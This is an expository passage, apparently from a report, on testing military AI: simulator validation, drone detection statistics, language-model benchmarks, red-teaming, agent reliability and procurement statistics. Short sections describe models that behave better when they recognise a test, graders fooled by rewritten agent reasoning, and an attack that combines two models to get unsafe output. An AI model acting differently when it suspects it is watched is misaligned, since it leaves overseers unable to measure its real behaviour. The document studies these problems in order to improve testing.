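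The pilots' observations were more informative than the absence of takeovers. Shield AI reports that in early flights its AI closed in too aggressively when attempting a gunshot, which made real engagements hard to manage. The simulator had scored this approach as a success. The pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to distance, and engineers built that into the training. Precision and safety improved in the next tests. The company concluded that simulated and real flight do not match one to one. Gray was blunter in KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, calling everything before actual flight "guesswork". The team feeds flight data back into the simulator, so each flight should make the next simulations a little more realistic.

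The early flights did not require the AI to find its opponent with radar or a camera, which is an important part of air combat. Eddins reports in *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development* that the AI in ACE always knew where the other aircraft was. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A's tests for lacking real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative opponents.

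Newer tests have partly answered the first objection. In 2026 the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force expects to finish installing a new radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. Testing the AI against an opponent who jams those sensors would be much harder.

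In another series, on evading missiles, developers tried to prepare AI for a simulator's errors by randomly varying the simulated physics during training, according to Aerospace America. They hoped the real aircraft's behavior would fall within the range they had simulated. The best versions moved from simple simulators to more detailed ones, and at least five reached the last stage, which consisted of about six live flights.

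### Correcting a simulator with a few live flights

Validating a simulator means finding out how much its results differ from reality, and under which conditions. The most efficient way is to fly a few live missions, re-create each one in the simulator, and compare the results. In the following invented example, the army measures the distance at which its drone first reports a vehicle.

| Flight | Simulator (m) | Live (m) | Simulator too high by (m) |
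|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,270 | 130 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 1,240 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,150 | 150 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 1,130 | 120 |
| 5 | 1,150 | 1,010 | 140 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 990 | 110 |
| 7 | 1,050 | 900 | 150 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 870 | 130 |

The simulator overestimates detection distance by 130 metres on average. The army has also simulated 10,000 missions covering the whole expected mix of conditions, with an average detection distance of 1,150 metres. Subtracting 130 metres gives a corrected estimate of 1,020 metres.

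The eight live flights alone give an average detection distance of 1,070 metres, with a margin of error of about 126 metres because the distance varies a lot from one flight to the next. The simulator's error varies much less, so the corrected estimate has a margin of only about 14 metres. The army would need about 440 live flights to get the same precision without the simulator. The correction also removes a bias, because the eight flights happened to take place in clearer air than the average mission.

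The correction and its margin hold only if the simulator's error is about the same in all conditions. Suppose the army makes a ninth flight in thick dust. The simulator predicts that the drone will report the vehicle at 700 metres, which the correction lowers to 570, but the drone reports it only at 350. The simulator evidently handles thick dust badly, and the army should either improve it or stop using it for those conditions. If the army had flown only in good weather, it would have quoted the narrow margin and overestimated the range in dust by 220 metres.

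Live flights are most valuable at the edges of the expected conditions and where two plausible versions of the simulator disagree. The Department of Defense suggests using simulation to predict which live tests would teach the most. It also advises comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. If a simulator gets the average right but its results vary half as much as real ones, it will understate how often the drone performs very badly. A sensible last step is to leave two or three flights out of the data used to correct the simulator, then check whether the corrected simulator predicts them.

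Each comparison validates the simulator for one version of the product. After retraining, the drone may rely on a detail that the simulator reproduces poorly, and the old correction may no longer apply.

### When simulated evidence cannot carry a safety claim

Simulated runs can show that a system is unsafe, provided that the failure isn't an artefact. Showing that it is safe is much harder, and in some cases no number of runs will do it:

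- the hazard depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as ice on a sensor;
- the claim covers conditions in which nobody has compared the simulator with live results;
- the simulated software or computer differs from the one that will fly;
- the AI learned in the same simulator, and may have adapted to its mistakes.

Running more simulated missions doesn't reduce the risk from hazards that the simulator omits. Suppose an army wants to claim that its drone causes fewer than one serious accident in 10,000 missions. It simulates 100,000 missions without an accident, which would support a rate below about 3 in 100,000 if the simulator were perfect. But the assessors think there is a 2 percent chance that the simulator omits a hazard that would cause an accident on one mission in 100. That possibility alone adds 0.02 × 0.01, or one accident in 5,000 missions, to the expected rate, which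 is twice the target.

Live missions do reduce this risk. A drone with the hidden hazard would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent live missions without an accident. After 300 accident-free missions, the assessors should lower their estimate of the probability that the drone has the hazard from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. At that probability, the hazard adds an average of about one accident per 100,000 missions.

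Rarer hidden hazards are much harder to rule out. If the assessors think there is a 20 percent chance that the system has a hazard that causes an accident once in 1,000 missions, that also adds one accident in 5,000 missions to the expected rate. The same 300 clean missions would lower this only to about one in 6,400, still well above the target. The army would need thousands of live missions, or a reason to believe that the hazard can't occur.

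Runtime assurance can sometimes provide that reason. If engineers can show that the monitor keeps the drone away from the ground and other aircraft whatever the AI commands, the claim about collisions depends mainly on the monitor, its sensors and the fallback, which are far easier to analyse than the AI. However, the monitor can enforce limits only on what it can measure. It can detect that the drone is too low, but it has no independent way to check whether the "armoured carrier" on the operator's screen is actually an ambulance.

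## Testing language models and AI agents

A language model is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, for example by answering a question. Pentagon staff can choose among Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on a department-wide portal, which added the last two in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as databases and mapping software, and run in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

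Testers can compare each output of a vehicle detector with a label, but a language model's task often has no single correct answer. To test an agent, they have to judge a long series of actions.

### Grading answers that have no single correct label

A headquarters might have a model summarise forty pages of reports on an enemy battalion. Two good summaries might not share a sentence, so counting the words a summary shares with a reference answer is a poor measure of its quality. A summary can also be accurate in every line and still fail because it leaves out a mined bridge.

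Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, but staff officers don't get a list of options that includes the right answer in their work. Experts can grade whole answers instead, but this is slow and they often disagree. A common compromise is a rubric, a list of specific requirements that an answer either meets or does not. Experts write it once, and then people or another language model can apply it to any number of answers.

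*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to test mission analysis, the step in which a military staff works out what its orders require before considering any plan. For each of ten invented crises, a model receives ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote the rubrics, which contain 1,257 pass/fail items in all. Some items cover facts stated in a single document, some require combining several facts, and some require a judgement that appears in no document.

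Each item has a weight. A critically important point is worth 9, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A brief loses 5 or 9 points for specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The score is:

score = (points earned − points lost) / all points available

A small rubric might have two critical items, four important ones and one slight one, worth 40 points in total. A brief that satisfies one critical item, two important ones and the slight one earns 21 points. If it also contains a 5-point mistake, it scores 16/40, or 0.40.

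The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.57. The next two scored 0.54 and 0.51. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so a buyer could not safely choose between the three. Across the sixteen main models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that needed a judgement. About six in ten failures were omissions. The test dates from October 2026, and developers have already replaced some of the models.

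The word limit is important because briefs can score well on a rubric by mentioning everything, but a commander with ten minutes to read would not prefer a longer brief. Without the limit, longer briefs scored much better (the rank correlation between length and score was 0.70, compared with 0.26 with the limit).

The test has no human baseline because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so nobody knows whether a competent staff would score above or below 62 percent.

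### Measuring the grader's error

A language model graded all these briefs, so its mistakes affect every score. To measure those mistakes, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four qualified planners independently grade the same 190 items. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders and corrects for chance, was a modest 0.42, and the planners split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, the model agreed with the majority of planners 78 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.54.

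That is higher than the planners' average agreement with one another (0.43), but the comparison favors the model because a majority's grades are more consistent than a single planner's. A fairer comparison leaves out each planner in turn and measures how well that planner and the model each agree with the majority of the other three. The planners averaged 0.52 and the model 0.46, so the model graded slightly worse than a typical planner.

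Its weakest results were on the most serious mistakes. Across the 22 majority verdicts on these, the planners found the mistake in two briefs and the model in ten. The model may have been too harsh, but the planners' notes suggest that the items were confusing, because a "pass" meant that the mistake was present.

The grading model also has no access to the source documents. This prevents it from replacing the experts' interpretation of the crisis with its own, but it means that an invented detail lowers a brief's score only if a rubric item covers it. This may partly explain the finding that models mostly omit things rather than get them wrong.

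Grader error usually makes products look more alike than they are. Consider a grader that passes 90 percent of the items experts would pass and 20 percent of those they would fail. A product that truly meets 60 percent of the requirements scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 percent, and one that meets 80 percent scores 76. The real gap of 20 points has shrunk to 14. If testers know the two error rates, they can work backwards:

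true rate = (observed rate − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20)

This works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates for every product. If the grader passes 30 percent of one product's failed items because the answers sound confident, a product with a true rate of 58 percent would score about 65 percent and beat the product with 60 percent. An army should therefore have experts check a sample of answers from each competing product, not just one sample drawn from all the answers.

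Language models that grade answers are known to favor those from their own model family. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues regraded briefs with models from two other developers and found no family preference larger than 0.03, and the ranking barely changed.

Model graders are less reliable when someone tries to fool them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions. This raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. In other research, rewording a rubric without changing its meaning altered the verdicts. Richard and colleagues conclude that model graders are better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system. That seems right for any purchase where a vendor could tune its product to the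 grader.

### Defence test sets for language models

The Pentagon's AI office began work on this problem with Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in February 2024. The company said military staff would help write and review test questions and reference answers, and the testers would keep both from developers. The Federation of American Scientists describes the work as a pilot for evaluating models meant for defence, and considers such pilots too ad hoc and narrow to keep pace with AI development. It wants the Pentagon to lead the testing, with questions specific to each region and mission.

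Companies and universities have since built several sets of their own. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, describe four that a company wrote to test its small military model, which runs on a laptop without a network. They sort test sets by how much experts contributed:

- In a gold set, experts write every question and answer without AI. The cyber operations set, with 142 items, is of this kind.
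- In a silver set, AI helps and experts check the result. Three Army officers vetted 180 items on infantry and other combat arms, 446 for combat medics and 5,000 on general military knowledge.
- In a bronze set, no military expert has checked the items. The company uses these only for development and does not publish the results.

The company keeps the questions hidden but lets US military personnel and civil servants ask to audit them. It generated its training data and the silver sets with the same basic process but different prompts, and searched for copies and near-copies. Its model could still have an advantage because it was trained on questions in a similar style.

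FitzGerald and colleagues compared their small model with GPT-5. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-5, so the scores are now mainly of interest for how FitzGerald's company interpreted them. On the cyber set at the medium setting, the small model's error was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, but the uncertainty was even larger and the company therefore recorded a tie. A tie in a test this small means only that the testers could not tell the models apart, and one could still be better. The company published errors only relative to GPT-5's, so an army cannot tell from them whether either model was good enough for a medic.

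Generating questions by machine makes larger test sets cheaper to build. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with 1,200 passages from US doctrine and defence news. Software turned these into 8,163 open questions, and GPT-5 then discarded those that were unclear or that the passage did not support. That left 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones. Filtering with a model is also cheap, but if GPT-5 misreads the doctrine, a question with a wrong answer could survive.

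Some test sets measure a model's tendencies instead of the correctness of its answers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS and Scale AI, presents 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offers two or three responses, such as attacking, threatening force or doing neither, and none is designated as correct. The researchers then swapped the countries involved, which produced 66,473 questions. If a model recommends an attack when the actor is Britain but not when it is China in an otherwise identical scenario, the country names must have caused the difference.

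The seven models in the first study often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added an eighth model, but all eight are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current products. The design is still useful. Its main weakness is clustering, since the 66,473 questions consist of 400 scenarios with about 166 variations each. Recommending different things for different countries isn't always a fault, because a sensible adviser would consider each country's forces and allies.

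Safety tests for civilian chatbots usually reward a model for refusing to discuss violence, but a military user may need it to answer. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) therefore uses 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and measures both accuracy and refusals. This problem arose in *MA-Bench*, where a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs partway through, including every brief on one crisis. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the incomplete briefs because a staff would have received the same fragments.

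*WARBENCH* (2026) tests models on 136 historical tactical scenarios under conditions like those in the field. Small models designed for portable devices broke legal rules in nearly 70 percent of cases, and performance fell sharply when the testers withheld information or compressed the models to four bits per parameter. One drawback of using historical battles is that models have probably read about many of them.

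### Red-teaming a chatbot

Fixed test questions reveal only the failures their writers thought of. In red-teaming, people look for other failures by deliberately trying to make a system fail. The Pentagon's AI office, working with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts red-team three language models for two uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as chatbots. The results, reported in January 2025, included over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, which the office planned to turn into test datasets for future products.

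A crowd of clinicians has a range of knowledge that a small team of engineers lacks. A nurse may notice that a summary has dropped an allergy, and a pharmacist may notice that two drugs in the advice interact. The 800 findings are not a failure rate, because participants were deliberately searching for failures. Several participants may also have found the same fault, so organisers who want to compare products need to record every attempt and merge duplicates.

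### Agent Network and the arithmetic of chains

Agents make testing harder, and the Pentagon is already fielding them. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the data company Palantir and the start-up Lumbra as contractors. It includes a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but no description of the tests.

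According to the announcement, the agents do not select or strike targets themselves, and commanders make every decision. This protects against bad options but much less against missing ones, because a commander who sees three options in a few seconds has little chance of noticing that a fourth, safer one is absent. If the agents fail mostly by omission, as the models in *MA-Bench* did, human approval will catch fewer of their failures than the announcement implies.

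An agent's reliability also falls as its tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent and uncorrected, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Over 100 steps, it is about 37 percent. To complete 95 percent of 20-step tasks without an error, an agent would need to get about 99.74 percent of its steps right.

Those conditions rarely hold exactly. If a check catches and repairs half the errors as they occur, the success rate over 20 steps rises to about 90 percent. If errors cluster, so that one task in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly, the rate is 99 percent. The rate can also fall below 82 percent, because single-step tests, like tests on recorded drone footage, start each step from clean inputs, while in a whole task an early error can spoil the inputs to later steps. Testers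 therefore need to run whole tasks to measure the success rate.

Even whole tasks need to be run more than once. An agent that completes 80 percent of its runs might succeed every time on 80 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 20, or it might succeed four times in five on every task. One run of each task can't distinguish these cases. The army can forbid using the agent for the 20 tasks it always fails, but this doesn't help if the failures are spread evenly across all the tasks.

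### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined how much established test methods can show about AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, UK and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test behind each practice, arriving at eight assumptions in four groups.

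| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | It combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and services stay the same | New tools and agents join after approval |
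| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early differences alter later steps, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did in separate tests | One agent's free-form text becomes another's input |
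| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | It works too fast, changes too much or delegates too widely |

Testers of image models already struggle to divide behaviour into classes, and retraining already makes old results doubtful. Memory is a more basic change because it can alter an agent's behaviour without a software update. When developers retrain a vehicle detection model, somebody knows about it and can order new tests. But an agent that has spent a month on watch in an operations room may behave differently from the one that testers approved, with no software change on record to prompt a retest.

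Composability is the easiest of the four to underestimate. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to separate agents and merges their answers. In a hypothetical case, the strike agent plans to hit the far bank of a river at 04:00, just before a brigade crosses. The supply agent efficiently schedules the brigade's fuel delivery for 07:00, and the reconnaissance agent schedules drones over the crossing from 06:00. Each plan is sound and would pass its own test, but the merged plan sends the brigade across short of fuel and without drone reconnaissance.

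In a human headquarters, the responsible officers would probably have found the conflict by talking to one another, but the system removed those conversations along with the officers' work. Testing the assembled system would expose the conflict, but only in the arrangements that testers try, and each new agent adds many more possible arrangements. Richard and colleagues also report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed improvement was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

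Models that are relatively safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. In one experiment, an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

The study covers only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Its conclusions rest on reasoning from the properties of agents, without tests of any, and the dozen experts interviewed were chosen through personal contacts. The conclusions are best read as a list of points on which a tester should demand evidence.

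### Claims that testers can still support

A case for fielding a system consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues think that agents mainly weaken the argument. A team can run every required test and report the results honestly without showing that the fielded agent will behave like the tested one.

They propose ten narrower claims to replace broad ones such as "This agent is safe for planning," which current methods cannot support. The narrower claims depend on methods that are mostly still immature. Four of the ideas behind them are especially useful to a buyer.

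An army can limit the tasks for which it approves an AI agent. Makers of self-driving cars define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then test within those limits. An army could similarly approve an agent only to draft fuel plans for one brigade, with an officer checking each draft. Limits are harder to define in war because the enemy will try to create conditions outside them.

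Testers can grade the steps an agent takes as well as the result. An agent might produce a good fuel plan after reading a file it had no permission to open, or after inventing a depot and later deleting it. A grader who sees only the final plan would pass both runs. Grading the steps requires a complete log of the agent's actions and takes far more work than checking the result.

Engineers can enforce some fixed rules with a separate program that checks the agent's output just before it becomes an action. For example, the program can block any order to move a unit without an officer's approval. It works much like the monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary, and it has a similar weakness. "Never leave the main attack unprotected" is a clear order to an officer, but it is very difficult to turn into a rule that a program can check.

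Finally, testers can measure how much results vary between runs from the same starting point, including the same memory, so that they can tell a real change from ordinary variation. This takes many runs, because an agent that succeeds in 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate between about 58 and 92 percent.

None of the ten claims covers supervisability, which Richard and colleagues identify as the largest gap because evidence for it requires experiments with human operators. This gap matters for Agent Network because its main public safeguard is a human commander. A high approval rate would not show that the safeguard works. Commanders might approve 98 percent of options because the options are good or because they have stopped reading them. Testers could tell which by slipping options they know are bad into an exercise and counting how many the commanders reject.

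### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Richard and colleagues leave out a possible ninth assumption, that the system can't distinguish a test from a mission. The assumption holds for a vehicle finder, which has no concept of a test. Language models, however, are trained on text about AI testing and can often recognize a test from clues such as a fictional country, an email address that doesn't work or a suspiciously convenient temptation. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replayed hacking scenario and more often stated that they were being tested.

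Such a result could mean that the newer models really are safer or that they behave better when they recognise a test, and the test alone can't show which is true.

The effect on the numbers can be large. Imagine an agent that does something dangerous in 5 percent of real missions. It recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see dangerous behaviour in only 0.2 × 5, or 1 percent, of their runs. Put generally, if the agent recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in them:

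rate in use = rate in tests / (1 − r)

If a model completes 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can normally conclude that its failure rate is at most about 1 in 100. With r at 0.8, they can conclude only that it is at most about 1 in 20, and as r approaches 1, the runs tell them almost nothing about the failure rate. Testers can compensate for a known r by adding runs, but they can only estimate r, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

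A test can also overestimate the danger, because a model that concludes a scenario is fictional might take risks that it would avoid with real people. Testers can reduce this bias by building tests from recorded missions, with real formats and ordinary clutter, and by checking whether the model's behaviour changes when they add or remove obvious signs of a test. If it does, they should not treat the score as an estimate of how the model will behave in use.

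### Testing after fielding

Real missions provide evidence that tests lack, because the agent is using its actual memory and tools with its actual users, and there is no test for it to recognise. Kapusta and colleagues argue that confidence in any fielded AI system must depend on continued checks, at set intervals or after particular events. Richard and colleagues go further and treat fielding an agent as a decision that the army keeps making. They suggest that evidence should have an expiry date and that a named owner should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

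They describe several ways to do this. One is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as testers approved it, give it and the current version the same sample of live inputs, and compare the results. Another is to reopen approval automatically when the agent's behaviour moves outside its measured range. Some monitoring software keeps updating its definition of normal behaviour, which helps it spot sudden changes but may cause it to accept a slow decline that a fixed reference would guard against.

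All these methods need someone to see what the agent does. On a classified network, the army can run monitoring software, but the vendor's engineers may not have clearance to read the logs, and few outsiders can check the army's conclusions. Monitoring more agents also takes more work. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), published by Defense One, cites an unnamed defence official outside the Agent Network programme who said that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge and suggested that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

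Models on disconnected devices are even harder to monitor. FitzGerald and colleagues built their laptop model partly because an enemy may destroy the data centre or the network that connects soldiers to it. If that happens, nobody at headquarters can see whether the model still works.

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 95 to 90 percent. By a rough calculation, the army would need about 150 graded tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. An isolated unit that completes five tasks a week would take 30 weeks to collect them. Ten connected units working at that rate could pool their results and have enough in three weeks. This works only if their agents have all changed in the same way, which may not be true of agents with separate memories.

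An isolated unit can still run a short fixed test on its own device every week and store the logs until it reconnects. It should test a copy of the agent and then delete the copy, so that the questions don't end up in the agent's memory. The test can catch a damaged file or a bad update, but it won't reveal much about new enemy deception, and the agent may well recognise it as a test.

The surest way to keep old test evidence valid is to prevent the agent from changing, by fixing its software and tools and wiping its memory after each mission. Richard and colleagues point out that this can remove the reason for using the agent. An agent that tracks ships at sea is useful partly because it carries information from one watch to the next. An army could reasonably accept losing that information on a laptop that spends months offline, and allow lasting memory only on networks where someone has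 the time and clearance to read the logs.

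## How test results enter decisions to buy and field

A score affects a purchase only if it reaches the people making a decision in time and answers the question they face. American programmes plan for this with a table, the integrated decision support key, that lists the main decisions and the test data each one needs. The Department of Defense guidebook advises programmes to draw it up early and keep updating it. For the vehicle finder, part of the table might look like this:

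| Decision | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an approach | Can software do this well enough to be worth buying? | Scores of existing models on a reference dataset |
| Award the contract | Which product suits the mission best? | Scores on the hidden test set |
| Accept delivery | Is this the product that won? | The same tests on the drone's own computer |
| Begin operational testing | Is it ready and safe for soldiers to try? | Simulations, bench tests and supervised flights |
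| Field it | Can a platoon do its mission with it? | Operational trials |
| Accept an update | Has anything become worse? | Repeat runs of the earlier tests |

The guidebook also suggests noting whether each test will happen once, several times or almost continuously. Developers usually train several models before they get a satisfactory one, so a schedule with a single round of tests will probably be too short.

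### Writing testable requirements

"Reliably finds military vehicles" is a poor requirement because two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a product meets it. A testable version specifies the score, the conditions and the minimum. For example, the product must find at least 85 percent of vehicles at 500 to 2,000 metres, and at least 70 percent in dust, with no more than one false alarm in ten minutes of flight.

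Comparisons with people are hard to test. The Department of Defense warns that "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one. If three analysts find 95, 88 and 75 percent of the vehicles, a product that finds 86 percent equals their average but does worse than two of them.

Other requirements are clear but too expensive to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the finder mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 10,000 for an armoured carrier, the army would need about 30,000 ambulance encounters without a mistake. If it can afford only 300, testers should say so before the limit becomes official. The army can then accept a looser limit or add a safeguard, such as a second look by the operator.

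The guidebook also warns that fixing evaluation criteria too early can interfere with development, because developers and testers learn what is possible by trying successive models. But if officials set the minimums after seeing the vendors' scores, they can choose ones that favour the vendor they already preferred. A sensible compromise is to experiment with early models, then fix the minimums before anyone runs the competing products on the hidden images.

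### Deciding whether to buy AI at all

Major American programmes go through an analysis of alternatives, which compares solutions by cost, schedule and performance. The options for a reconnaissance platoon might be the vehicle finder, a better thermal camera or more analysts to watch the video. The guidebook treats AI as a design choice, so the requirement should specify how many vehicles the platoon has to find without requiring a neural network.

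A reference dataset is useful here because the army can run existing models on it before any vendor has built a product. Suppose the finder is worth its price only if it finds at least 80 percent of vehicles, because below that analysts would have to watch all the video anyway. If an existing model finds 84 percent on representative images, that suggests the idea is feasible. If the best existing model finds 50 percent, the thermal camera may be the safer choice.

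The comparison should include the cost of testing. A machine-learning product needs labelled data, accredited datasets and new tests after each update, while a camera needs far less. Testing costs also vary between AI designs, and a runtime monitor needs its own tests.

### Contract terms for data and models

An army's request for bids can help an enemy. If the published minimum performance requirement is lower in dust than in other conditions, it reveals where the army expects its software to perform poorly. The Department of Defense suggests publishing only general requirements and giving the details to registered companies at closed meetings or in classified requests.

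The contract then determines what testers can examine. According to the guidebook, standard contract language predates the recent growth of machine learning, so "data" may not include the data used to train and test a model, and "software" may not include the model. An army that believed it had bought all the data and software could therefore have no clear right to the parameters or the training images. Contracts under the standard federal purchasing rules need particular care, because those rules presume that the government will generally not pay for data. Other types of agreement leave more room for negotiation.

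Access to the training data lets testers search it for copies of the test images and identify conditions it doesn't cover. Vendors may resist sharing this data, especially if they generated synthetic images by a method they consider valuable. Access to the model's parameters lets testers run white-box attacks and keep a fixed copy for later comparisons. Records of earlier versions also help, because a product whose performance fluctuated during development may do so again after an update.

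Diagnostic instruments record what happens inside the product during a mission. If the drone misses a tank, the recording might show that the image was blurred, that the model's confidence was just below the threshold, or that the report never reached the screen. Successes need checking too, because a model that found a tank by recognising the gravel around it may fail elsewhere. The guidebook recommends considering whether to keep the instruments for the product's whole life. The army has to specify them early because they take up space, add weight and use power. It may also want to measure the operator's workload.

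All this can expose a vendor's intellectual property. The guidebook suggests that it might sometimes be worth asking for bids at several levels of disclosure, with testers estimating how much time or money each level would save. In this invented example, testers expect to need fewer staged flights if they can see more of the product:

| What the vendor shares | Bid | Extra testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
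| The product only | $10.0m | $3.0m | $13.0m |
| The model's parameters too | $11.0m | $1.5m | $12.5m |
| Parameters and training data | $12.5m | $0.5m | $13.0m |

The middle bid is cheapest for a single round of testing. If the army expects to retest the product every few months, the training data could easily save more than they cost.

### Choosing between two vendors

Suppose two vendors reach the final round. Testers run both products on the same 400 sequestered images, each showing one vehicle in a separate encounter. Vendor A's product finds 364 vehicles (91 percent) and vendor B's finds 352 (88 percent).

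| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 334 | 30 |
| A missed it | 18 | 18 |

The 334 vehicles that both found and the 18 that both missed say nothing about which product is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 48 images on which they disagreed:

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that if the products were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time. An exact version of the test gives about 11 percent. A p-value of 0.08 does not mean that A has a 92 percent chance of being better. Pairing the images still helps, because a test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of images would give a p-value of about 0.17.

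By the usual 5 percent standard, the army hasn't shown that A is better. At the same rate of disagreement, it would need about 1,040 images to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of 3 points. It still has to buy something, and A would be the better choice at the same price if only overall recall mattered. But the gap is uncertain enough that a lower price or better access to data could reasonably decide the contract.

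The results look quite different when testers separate the dusty images from the rest.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dusty images | 25 (62.5%) | 32 (80.0%) |
| 360 other images | 339 (94.2%) | 320 (88.9%) |
| All 400 images | 364 (91.0%) | 352 (88.0%) |

Outside dust, A is clearly better. No matter how the 48 disagreements divide between the two groups, the p-value for A's lead there is at most about 0.003. In dust, B is probably better, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many vehicles each product found that the other missed. If B found ten that A missed and A found three that B missed, the p-value is about 0.05. The overall gap is modest largely because A's lead outside dust and B's lead in dust partly cancel out.

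The better product therefore depends on how much of the mission takes place in dust. If the share is 10 percent, as in the test set, A finds more vehicles. If it is 40 percent, B would find about 85 percent of the vehicles and A about 82 percent. They would find equal numbers if dust made up about 23 percent of the mission, but 40 dusty images are too few to estimate that share well. With the ten-to-three split, the margin of error on B's lead in dust is about 17 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 13 to almost 90 percent. Another 140 dusty images would narrow the range to roughly 17 to 36 percent if the measured lead stayed the same. For an army that expects to fight in a desert, those images are probably worth buying before it signs the contract.

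Minimum scores can also settle the choice. Only A passes if the rule is 90 percent recall overall, and only B passes if the rule is 70 percent in every condition, because A falls short in dust. Both rules sound reasonable, so an official who had already seen the scores could choose the winner by choosing the rule. The army should write down the minimums, the mission weights and the list of conditions in advance. The list matters because testers who compare two equally good products in ten separate conditions have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one difference that looks significant at the 5 percent level.

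The rule also has to allow for sampling error. A product whose true recall in dust is exactly 70 percent would find 32 or more of 40 vehicles about 11 percent of the time, so B's result is not strong evidence that it meets the minimum. If the army wanted 95 percent confidence, B would have to find at least 34 of the 40.

Because every image contains a vehicle, this test measures only recall. A product could mark every rock as a vehicle and still get a perfect score. Before comparing the two products, testers also need to run both on images of empty ground, with the same confidence thresholds.

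The army may not have to choose permanently between A and B. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered programme managers to enforce modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. A drone built that way could use B's model in the dusty season and A's for the rest of the year, but the army would then have to retest both.

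### Acceptance and production

The vendor may deliver something different from what it entered in the competition, perhaps because it had to compress the model. Testers can compare the delivered file's digital fingerprint with the original, then run the product on the drone's own computer. If they find any change, the competition score no longer counts as evidence about the delivered product.

An acceptance test also needs enough images to be fair to both the buyer and the supplier. A contract might, for example, require a measured recall of at least 85 percent on new images.

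| Number of images | Chance of rejecting a product with a true recall of 88% | Chance of accepting a product with a true recall of 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 14% | About 26% |
| 400 | About 3% | About 7% |

With 100 images, the army has about a one in four chance of paying for a product that falls short by 3 points, and the vendor could lose its payment despite delivering a good product.

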